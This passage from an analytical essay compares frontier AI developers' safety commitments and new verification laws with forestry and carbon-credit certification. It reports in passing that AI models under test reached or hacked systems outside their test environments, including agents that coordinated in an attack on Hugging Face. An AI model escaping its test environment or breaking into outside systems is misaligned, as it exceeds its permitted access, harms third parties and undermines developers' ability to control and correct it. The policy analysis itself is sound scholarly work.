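The test may also never come. The AICPA is revising the criteria for SOC 2 and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026)). If AIUC-1 spreads as an attachment to SOC 2, procurement staff may add it to a form that vendors already fill in every year, and vendors will renew it without much thought. That would bring AIUC-1 close to cognitive legitimacy without anyone deciding that AIUC ought to make the rules. The FSC had to win that argument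 with its members. A certificate added to an existing form could become routine much faster, and nobody would learn whether its holders would accept a decision that went against them.

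## Safety commitments by frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their critics worry more about models that help someone make a biological weapon or that break into computers on their own than about chatbots that promise the wrong refund. OpenAI and Anthropic hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but these don't determine which models are too dangerous to release. The developers have made promises about that, first to governments and later in policies they write themselves.

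### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed the following July. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming) and to share what they learned with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model. The promises were to last until laws on the same subjects came into force.

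The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have kept releasing models without the promises ever applying. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept these commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024, and gave the company a point for each indicator they found enough evidence it had met. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13%, and the average was 53%.

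Companies scored worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero. Some hardly build models, so they have few weights to guard. Others may have good reasons to keep their security secret, and under this method even excellent security scores zero if it is undisclosed. The scores therefore measure disclosure as much as conduct, and the companies had promised disclosure on only one of the eight commitments. It is also unclear how much the promises changed the companies' behavior. The six top scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and may have done most of this work anyway.

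At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies went further, and four more joined them later. According to the 2025 paper *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risk below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would do this.

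By December 2025, only 12 of the 20 companies that had promised to publish a safety framework had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists France's Mistral and three Chinese companies among those without a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Four developers had made an earlier promise, in 2023, to let governments test models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a report that three of them had yet to give British testers that access by April 2024.

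### What a framework contains

Most frameworks use if-then rules. If a model reaches a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before developing it further or releasing it. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI can't release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well.

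METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. METR compared the 12 frameworks and found that all of them describe ways to stop people from misusing a model's dangerous abilities. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

The thresholds have turned out to be hard to use, unlike a forestry standard under which an auditor can measure whether a company left 50 feet of trees beside a stream. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) adds that by the time such a study is finished, more powerful models are available.

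SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Anthropic has since replaced the policy SaferAI scored. Low scores are to be expected when the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, so a more useful figure is 54%, which a company would score if it copied the best practice found among the 12.

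For example, if one company scores 90% for audits and 10% for thresholds, and another scores the reverse, each averages 50% with equal weights, but a company that copied both strengths would score 90%. Most developers promise much less than other companies, taken together, have already put in writing. But publishing a commitment may be easier than acting on it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers, and such companies may face less pressure to act on what they publish.

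Many of the promises also leave the company free to decide later. Companies write that they "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate", even when the step is as serious as a pause in development. Judge-Lord and colleagues' coding of forest standards would class such a rule as flexible, their lowest category. Like the earlier study of the White House commitments, this one scored documents, so a company with a vague framework may be more careful in practice than it appears.

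### Who checks, and what follows a breach

Anthropic's current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is among the more detailed on these points. Under it, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its own experts write the report, and the chief executive and a designated member of staff decide whether it is good enough. The board and a separate trust then receive it. Their approval is needed only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

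Outsiders have a smaller role. Anthropic must get a full external review of a report if the public version leaves out important information and the model it covers can replace Anthropic's researchers or is dramatically speeding up AI progress. The trust can also ask for a review. Anthropic picks the reviewers, with the trust's approval, and they can't have a financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete report and may publish their criticisms. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

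Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously. The company investigates, corrects what it finds and informs the board every quarter. When a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public. This is much more than most developers have promised. Seven of the 12 frameworks SaferAI scored got zero for internal audit. But no outsider can take anything away from Anthropic under the policy, whereas the FSC's certifiers can at least withdraw a certificate.

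Each frontier AI developer writes its own safety rules, which bind only that company and which it can rewrite. There is no common standard that could support a certificate. Campaigners, customers and competitors have no vote on the rules, and no accreditation body oversees outside reviewers. A bank that wanted to buy only from safe developers couldn't require certification in its contracts, so it would have to read a dozen documents and decide for itself which one was strict enough.

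Anthropic's chief executive thinks something like market pressure works anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Good AI researchers are scarce, so their choices could give them real leverage over developers, and forestry had nothing quite like it. But Amodei gives no figures, and his account flatters his own company. Recruits also have to judge companies by reputation, and without a common standard, a company can gain a good reputation from a well-written framework.

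### Easing a promise because others made none

Some developers have weakened their promises. In February 2025 xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" show them unredacted versions of what it publishes. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately into something it "may" do. Stelling and colleagues also found weakened commitments in a revision of Google DeepMind's framework, and couldn't find a clear justification for either company's changes. OpenAI's first framework included a team to look for kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet, but OpenAI didn't commit to one in the later version.

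Anthropic made the biggest change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic ended that commitment in February 2026. Its policy now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to do the latter alone. It still makes a narrower promise to delay as needed if it clearly leads in building a highly capable model. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

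The same revision tightened the policy in other ways, adding the regular risk reports, the external reviews and a list of public goals on which Anthropic grades itself. Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, and its policy page still showed the July version as current on 2 December.

Anthropic gives a "collective action problem" as its reason. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

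This argument depends on how much one developer's pause would increase the risk from another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If one pauses, the total falls from 4 points to 2, so the pause does harm only if it raises the other developer's risk by more than 2 points. For example, if the pause ended safety research that had been keeping the other developer's risk down, and that risk rose from 2 points to 5, the total would rise from 4 points to 5. An outsider can't easily check how large this effect is, and a company that would rather not pause has an interest in believing that it is large. Zwerts argued similarly that if certified companies stayed out of intact forests, a worse logger might go in.

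This resembles the pressure on certification programs in Bernstein and Cashore's second phase to ease their standards because most of the industry has not joined. But a certification program eases its rules to bring more companies in, and campaign groups inside it can resist. Anthropic eased its own rule without expecting anyone to join. Its board approved the change, and nobody outside the company had the power to stop it. A developer can change its own framework, whereas a logging company that dislikes an FSC rule has to win a vote or give up its certificate.

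The timing of the change is also what one would expect from a company that weighs costs. Anthropic reports that it met its existing safeguards at reasonable cost. It changed the policy before it reached the higher levels, where it expected the safeguards to be extremely expensive or impossible to achieve alone, and it acknowledges that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. On the other hand, Anthropic could have kept the old promise and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always pass. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It also published its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast favourably with the unexplained changes elsewhere.

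One commenter in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, called Anthropic's move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive", and said that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on other companies. Zvi writes in a blog post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its word, and that some have stopped trusting any such commitment. Like Greenpeace when it criticised the FSC, these critics had expected the rules to bind, but Greenpeace was a member of the FSC and could leave it, an option the critics of Anthropic did not have.

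### Evaluators and critics

In the three-phase account, opponents who keep dealing with each other can slowly become a community that accepts shared rule. Some of the conditions for this exist in frontier AI. Companies adopted an idea from METR, an outside evaluator, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly the same access as employees.

Much of what outsiders know about recent failures comes from the companies themselves. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Anthropic reported four cases. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) notes that OpenAI also described how its agents had coordinated during an incident involving Hugging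 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An evaluator embedded in a company could check such accounts, but only while the company allows access.

Employees can also report safety problems, but they depend on the company to listen and to protect them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In SaferAI's study, Anthropic scored 90% for its rules on speaking up, in which it promises to protect employees from retaliation if they report breaches. OpenAI, whose framework included a whistleblower policy but no such promise, scored 25%.

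Suppose an employee gives an outside evaluator information that the company considers confidential but that the evaluator needs in order to judge a risk. Without a shared program, the company decides under its own policy whether the employee did wrong. A shared program would need a rule on this that a developer couldn't write alone. Similarly, an FSC certifier interviews local people whether or not the forest owner likes what they say.

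Many critics want something other than better frameworks. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Forest campaigners attacked companies that refused certification, and a company could end the attack by joining the program. But a developer can't satisfy Team Human by adopting a stricter framework, so the campaign gives it no reason to adopt one.

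### Three routes between companies and the state

Governments have been involved with these promises from the start, so it matters what the promises do to public law. Graeme Auld took up the question with three other scholars. Auld, Casovan and colleagues (2022), in *Governing AI through ethical standards*, describe three pathways:

- Companies or campaigners use private rules to oppose and fend off the state, so that it regulates less.
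- They use them to engage and push the state to adopt particular rules.
- They use them to lead and inspire the state, by providing a model that changes what lawmakers think is possible.

In the 2022 article, engaging and pushing were the pathways that best fitted AI ethics standards. The Responsible AI Institute's *RAI Institute is published in the Journal of European Public Policy!* gives the institute's own work on a certification program as one example. Two of the article's four authors disclosed that they worked there, so they were partly describing their employer's strategy. The authors also expected the fit to change, for instance after a conspicuous AI failure. The pathways are ideal types, and they predate the safety frameworks, so the frameworks are a fair test of them.

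The case for leading and inspiring is strong. Anthropic published its policy in 2023, and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Laws followed, including California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, including for models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act also requires frameworks. In the European Union, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Anthropic says the voluntary policies helped inform all three, and GovAI, a research organisation, goes further and calls them a foundation for such laws. The original idea came at least partly from METR.

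California's lawmakers adopted the form of the frameworks but left most of the content to the companies. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. If one company promises to wait for outside tests before every release, another says only that it may consider such tests, and both skip them, only the first has clearly broken its framework. A company can therefore lower its legal risk by promising less. The fines are also small compared with the money developers raise. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, or at least 30,000 times the maximum fine.

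The EU's code limits this problem by setting some of what the documents must contain. For example, a developer's risk levels must be measurable, and at least one must be a level that its model has not yet reached. The code is the closest thing frontier developers have to a common standard, and a public authority receives the documents. But the code came from a government process, and customers play no part in it.

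Developers also engage with government and push for legislation. OpenAI published *A blueprint for a federal framework* on 2 June 2026, in the week its chief executive met congressional leaders. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that it appeared a day after a White House executive order on AI and alongside a bipartisan draft bill. The blueprint lists the industry's voluntary commitments among the building blocks for a federal system. Amodei wants legislation to cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself without people, and the overall pace of development. Anthropic has started to do some of this voluntarily, partly to show its support.

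The fending-off pathway has taken an unexpected form. Auld and colleagues pictured companies using private rules to keep the state away, but the White House is now promoting such rules itself. On 29 September 2026, after the disclosures about models that had reached outside systems, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu reads the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response. The White House has also proposed a national policy that would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). It was still a proposal in July, but if Congress enacted it, SB 53 might not survive.

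Signing didn't commit the companies to that view. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The accord's text allows for later laws. So in 2026 Anthropic followed all three pathways at once, depending on which government it was dealing with and who was describing the result.

### Short of the first phase

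The accord includes measures that the frameworks lacked. Mascellino lists four layers: controls on the model, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. None of the six signatories had scored above 25% for internal audit in SaferAI's study, and only OpenAI had a well-described board committee for risk. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

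This looks a lot like the early SFI, which also began without outside audits or an independent board. But SFI started with one code for all its members, which frontier developers still don't have, and it changed because it had a rival that buyers took seriously. No campaigner-backed program with a stricter standard is competing for the developers' customers. The government's testing arrangements don't replace such a program, because buyers can't insist on rules that aren't public. Nolan reports that in August 2026 the government agreed on a voluntary framework with the leading companies but kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers.

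Judged by the phase markers, the frameworks have not reached even the initiation phase. The companies are all close to the standard, as early members usually are, but only because each wrote its own. Critics score the companies and sometimes shame them, as happens in the second phase, but there is no program for the shamed companies to join. The marker for political legitimacy can't apply, because each company makes all the decisions under its own framework.

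Anthropic seems to want something closer to certification. In its policy, it recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. It suggests that standards bodies and auditors might do this through voluntary mechanisms until governments do. A program for a dozen or so developers should be easier to organise than one for thousands of forest owners. It is also more fragile, because if one important developer refuses to join, all the others can use the excuse that Anthropic has already used.

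A voluntary program would still need some way to make developers join, and customers may not put enough pressure on them. A company that buys a chatbot suffers if the chatbot leaks its data, but it bears only a tiny share of the harm from a pandemic that the chatbot helped cause. Some of the most worrying models may also not be for sale. Anthropic's risk reports have to cover internal models that carry out large-scale research on their own, and SB 53 also covers internal use. A retailer could put pressure on MacMillan Bloedel by canceling an order because the company needed to sell its timber, but customers can't do the same with a model that its developer doesn't sell.

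## Certification tied to public law: carbon credits and AI verifiers

Most certification programs fill a gap that governments have left, but the Gold Standard, a label for carbon credits, started from an existing treaty and tried to correct its side effects. Levin and colleagues call this relationship symbiotic and argue that it gives a private program an easier path to legitimacy than the one Bernstein and Cashore described.

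### A private label on top of the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions for rich countries but not for poor ones. Under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a rich country could meet part of its target by paying for a project that cut emissions in a poor country. One such project was a hydropower station in China's Hubei province, which would supply 57,440 megawatt-hours a year in place of electricity from thermal power plants. If those plants released 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the station would earn credits for about 52,000 tonnes a year, and the country that bought them could emit that much more.

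This helps the climate only if the project depends on the money from credits, a condition called additionality. If the developer would have built the station anyway, nothing offsets the buyer's extra 52,000 tonnes, and total emissions rise. Critics thought the CDM defined additionality too loosely to prevent this.

Critics also complained that the CDM neglected its other official purpose of helping poor countries develop sustainably. Nobody had defined sustainable development, and projects earned credits only for reducing emissions. A project that stopped a factory from releasing industrial gases could earn credits while doing little for people nearby. Large dams and single-crop plantations also qualified, even though they can harm wildlife. Local people had little time to comment on projects, and many had no internet access or couldn't read the documents.

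Governments could have renegotiated the rules, but that would have been slow, and they might have lost commitments they had already won. In 2002 WWF, which had also helped to create the FSC and the MSC, started the Gold Standard instead. A project needed approval from the CDM's Executive Board and also had to pass three private screens:

1. Project type. The Gold Standard limited the kinds of project that could apply, while the CDM also accepted fossil-fuel projects.
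2. Baseline and additionality. The developer had to estimate what emissions would have been without the project, and show that the project wasn't business as usual.
3. Sustainable development. The project had to bring social and environmental benefits besides the cut in emissions.

The label was meant for projects like one in Zambia that replaced kerosene lamps with small solar lanterns, trained local people to build them, and bought materials locally where it could.

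By September 2008 the Gold Standard had over 200 validated projects in more than 30 countries, representing about 15 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The buyers were mostly organisations that wanted to look green or set an example. The 2006 football World Cup offset its emissions with Gold Standard credits, and Virgin Atlantic offered them to passengers. Canada's environment ministry bought credits for 430 tonnes from a project in Honduras for the 2005 climate conference. Its reasons included pressure from campaign groups, lower risk and the benefits for local people.

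### Why the path looked easier

Levin and colleagues placed the Gold Standard in the first phase, initiation, because it had few projects and a niche market. They took the prominence of its role-model buyers as a sign that it had not yet won wide support. But they expected its second phase to go differently from forestry's.

They expected fewer rivals because a newcomer would have to compete with a label already linked to an intergovernmental program. Without a rival, the Gold Standard would be under less pressure to lower its requirements.

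They also thought the label needed less justification. Sceptics can ask why, if the problem a forest program addresses is so serious, the government isn't dealing with it, but that objection didn't apply to a label attached to a UN treaty. People who had accepted carbon trading could still argue about how to measure a project's benefits, but opponents find it easier to agree on such details than on whether markets should be used to protect the environment at all. The label still had to serve its supporters' interests, since the treaty didn't oblige anyone to use it.

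A weakness in the argument about rivals is that a competitor could have built a less demanding label on the CDM in the same way. Gold Standard projects needed the CDM's approval, but the CDM didn't require its projects to carry the Gold Standard label.

### After Kyoto

In the voluntary market, where companies buy credits without a legal obligation, the Verified Carbon Standard soon became much larger than the Gold Standard. Business groups helped to found it, and the nonprofit Verra now runs it. It accepted the CDM's methods for calculating emission cuts but approved projects itself, and it left most social and environmental benefits to optional labels. The prediction of fewer rivals therefore failed in the most important case. The CDM's technical work may even have helped the Verified Carbon Standard compete, since it didn't have to invent its own methods.

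Relying on the CDM also proved risky for the Gold Standard in the long term. The price of CDM credits collapsed around 2012, when the first Kyoto period ended and European companies, the main buyers, needed few of them. The Paris Agreement of 2015 then created a separate crediting mechanism, and countries agreed on its basic rules in 2021. Levin and colleagues had warned that the Gold Standard's status would be ambiguous at best if governments abolished the CDM. The Gold Standard survived the CDM's decline by certifying projects on its own authority, and in 2017 it reorganised its standard around the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It became more like an ordinary certification program, competing for buyers.

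The prediction of lower hurdles is harder to judge. The link to Kyoto probably made the Gold Standard credible sooner. But Levin and colleagues themselves noticed that adoption was slow, and credibility with governments didn't bring in most buyers.

They had also listed a possible future in which the public program adopts the private one's criteria. The Paris mechanism moved in that direction in 2024, when its supervisory body required every project to assess its effects on sustainable development using a common tool. If this works well, the Gold Standard will have helped to show that such tests are practical, but it will have less to offer beyond what the public program already requires.

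### Ball's proposal for AI

The Gold Standard gained credibility from public law, but the rewards for certification still came from buyers. Buyers put little pressure on frontier AI developers over catastrophic risks, so some people want the law to provide the reward as well.

Honest developers can even be worse off. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and potential plaintiffs information they can use against it. A risk the company recorded but didn't fix may hurt it more in court than one it never recorded. A certificate that also gave legal protection could remove this disadvantage.

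Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a certificate of this kind. It would protect developers from some claims in tort, the branch of law under which an injured person can sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. The scheme has seven steps:

1. A legislature authorises a government commission to license private regulators that are competent and independent of the industry.
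2. AI developers can opt in by seeking a certificate from one of them. The private regulator publishes its own safety and security standards and audits each developer once a year.
3. A certified developer is safe from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The commission periodically audits the private regulators and renews their licences.
5. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent gets no protection.
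6. A private regulator can withdraw the protection from a developer that doesn't comply with its standards.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a private regulator that behaves negligently, for example by ignoring breaches.

The commission does roughly what an accreditation body does for forest certifiers. But the FSC's certifiers all audit against the FSC's standard, while Ball's regulators each write their own standards and compete on cost and method.

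Ball took much of this from *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They also wanted governments to license several competing regulators, but they would require each company to choose one and allow it to switch. Under Ball's version, a developer can stay out and risk being sued. Ball sees this option as creating a second kind of competition, between the new system and existing law.

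Ball defends the legal protection by comparing AI with other basic technologies. If a fraudster cheats people over the telephone, the victims can't sue the phone company. Ball thinks that AI will be just as widely useful and that juries with no expertise shouldn't set its first safety standards one lawsuit at a time. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of what American tort cases award, compared with 85% under a federal program for vaccine injuries.

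The protection covers only misuse by others, so a developer would remain liable if its own model escaped from a test and started defrauding people. It would not have covered the incidents of 2026 in which models under test broke into outside systems. Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as full protection only for incidents that cause less than $500 million of property damage.

### Connecticut's pilot

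Connecticut has passed a cautious version of this idea in section 47 of a consumer-protection law, House Bill 5222 (Connecticut General Assembly, *Public Act No. 26-100*, 2026). The state's Department of Consumer Protection will approve up to five independent verification organizations, private bodies that check whether AI models follow good practice in preventing injury, property damage, privacy violations and other harms.

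An applicant must name the harms it will cover. For each one, it must propose an acceptable level of risk, a way to measure that risk and a numerical target. It must also explain how it will keep checking models after verifying them, and disclose its governance and conflict-of-interest policy. So the private body writes the standard and the state decides whether it is good enough, much as Ball suggested.

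Once approved, a verifier must report to the department every year and require its clients to take part openly. It must also have a procedure for reassessing a verified model, and suspending the verification if necessary, when the developer makes a material change, such as to the model's training data or intended use. This trigger is stricter than a yearly audit and suits products that change as often as AI models do.

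The legal reward is much smaller than Ball's. A developer can present its verification as evidence when a private party sues over injury or property damage, but only if the harm falls within the verifier's approved scope. The act doesn't make the evidence decisive, and the developer can't use it against the attorney general or a state agency. A developer that acted recklessly, misled the verifier, or failed to make a correction the verifier required can't use it at all.

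Even this benefit may be smaller than it looks. Mueller and Yoo pointed out that American courts can already treat compliance with an accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care, so a developer might have been able to use a respected private certificate in court without state approval. State approval could make that evidence more persuasive.

The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) says that section 47 replaced a similar pilot in Senate Bill 5 that was meant to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. Unlike section 47, an earlier draft of Senate Bill 5 included a safe harbor separate from the pilot, according to a summary from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The safe harbor would have given companies using AI some protection from the state's privacy and unfair-trade laws if they followed approved guidelines.

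The section takes effect on 1 October 2027, so Connecticut has no approved verifiers yet. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, with help from a policy institute at the University of Connecticut, and the institute reports to the legislature a month later. That leaves at most 15 months for verifiers to apply, win approval and assess models. The evaluation will probably contain more evidence on how many companies took part than on whether their models became safer. The pilot ends on 31 March 2031.

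### California, Illinois and Virginia

By the time it became law, California's SB 813 had also lost most of the legal benefit it offered developers. An earlier version would have given developers of certified models a legal presumption in their favour, according to Legiplex's bill-tracking page, *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under the final text, on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Developers do not have to hire a verifier, and the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide how it will designate verifiers.

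The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026 together with AB 1405, which sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits it covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate system while national and international standards were still developing.

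Other states are taking different approaches. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors.

Illinois therefore does not need to attract volunteers. Anthropic's chief executive now wants something similar nationally. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes his June essay, which calls for compulsory outside testing of models above a certain size and compares it to the approval of aircraft. In 2024 Anthropic had argued for developing such a system gradually. If many governments follow Illinois, voluntary verification will matter mainly as a source of trained auditors and tested methods.

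### Will verifiers compete by being lenient?

Isman estimates that forest companies will pay extra for a lenient certifier. AI developers would have the same reason to seek out a lenient one. To counter this, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a private regulator's licence, all of its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong.

Suppose misuse lawsuits would cost an unprotected developer $40 million a year on average. A strict regulator costs $10 million, including required fixes, and a lax one costs $4 million. Choosing the lax regulator saves $6 million but risks losing protection worth $40 million. The saving is worth it unless the choice raises the yearly chance of losing protection by more than 15 percentage points.

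So the threat to revoke a private regulator's licence works only if the commission is quite likely to act. It might hesitate if the regulator had certified half the industry, because revocation would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once. The FSC was in a similar position over its rule on intact forests, and it granted exemptions.

Connecticut gives its commissioner wide discretion. The commissioner can drop a verifier if a model it passed causes the kind of harm that verification was supposed to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. This usually means waiting until someone is hurt. The act also doesn't settle what happens to the other models the verifier had passed, so it is unclear whether its clients would share the punishment. In Ball's scheme, that shared punishment is meant to keep clients away from lax verifiers.

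### Who pays, and who knows enough?

Capture is a separate danger from leniency, because verifiers may come to see things the industry's way even if no company shops around for a lenient one. Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and some still own shares. Ball suggests making staff sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These rules are sensible, but the field has so few experts that a tight cap could leave a verifier unable to do the work.

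The other difficulty is paying for investigations. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan 2026) reports that METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing credits. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as the attackers. An investigation on that scale is hard to do without the company's help, and the company can refuse to help next time. OpenAI's help in this case doesn't show that METR went easy on it.

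California's law lets a developer pay its verifier at market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. A developer unhappy with the result can still hire a different verifier the next year. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects to company-selected assessors and proposes a central body to handle accreditation and funding. Stopping developers from choosing and paying their assessors would address leniency, but it would also end the competition between regulators that Ball, and Hadfield and Clark, consider the main advantage of their schemes.

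### Is the protection too generous?

Under Ball's full proposal, someone who loses their savings to a fraud carried out with a certified model could sue only the fraudster, who may be impossible to find. Ball compares the proposal with vaccines, but the vaccine program has a fund that pays injured people, and Ball's seven steps don't include one.

A developer that can't lose a lawsuit also has less reason to do anything beyond the standard. Ball replies that the certificate would require more care than the law does now, so fewer people would be hurt. That depends on how good the standards are, and nobody has written them yet.

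Connecticut and California avoid most of this problem by leaving the decision to the court, but this gives them less to offer developers. Take the developer that faces $40 million a year in lawsuits and would pay $10 million for certification. Full protection leaves it $30 million better off. If the certificate is only evidence and cuts expected losses by a fifth, certification saves the developer $8 million, and it will stay out unless customers or its reputation make up the other $2 million. A state that wants volunteers has to either offer strong legal protection, which leaves some victims worse off, or hope that the market provides enough additional benefit.

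### A legal incentive in place of legitimacy?

The Gold Standard drew credibility from the state, but its members joined because of buyers. Ball's private regulators would get all their authority from the commission, so they would lack the first feature of non-state market-driven certification. A developer could obey one for years because protection from lawsuits was worth $40 million to it, whether or not it accepted the regulator's right to make rules. If the developer complied with a ruling that cost it $20 million, an observer could conclude only that the protection was worth more to it than the ruling cost.

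Legal backing could still, arguably, speed up real acceptance. In forestry, distrustful opponents kept talking mostly because of pressure from customers, which frontier AI developers largely escape. A legal reward could also keep opponents talking, and acceptance might then grow out of habit, as March and Olsen thought possible. The reward would also get the attention of company directors. Levin and colleagues note that boards treat certification as a business decision for managers but see legal compliance as their own responsibility.

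But developers would have to spend that time in a forum with their critics, and the new laws hardly provide one. The July version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write standards, with seats for workers, civil society and an academic expert as well as AI companies. The law that passed instead has working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency makes the decisions and is supposed to consult labor and consumer groups "as appropriate". In Connecticut, each verifier writes its own standard, and campaign groups have no vote on it.

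As they stand, these laws seem more likely to replace legitimacy with an incentive than to speed it up, and in Connecticut and California the incentive is small. In Connecticut, that could make developers' other reasons for getting verified easier to see. If the legislature lets the pilot lapse in 2031, the special rule about evidence will presumably lapse too, and developers that joined for that rule should then stop paying. If others carry on, and still make corrections that neither their customers nor the courts require, that would be better evidence of acceptance than anything frontier AI has produced so far.
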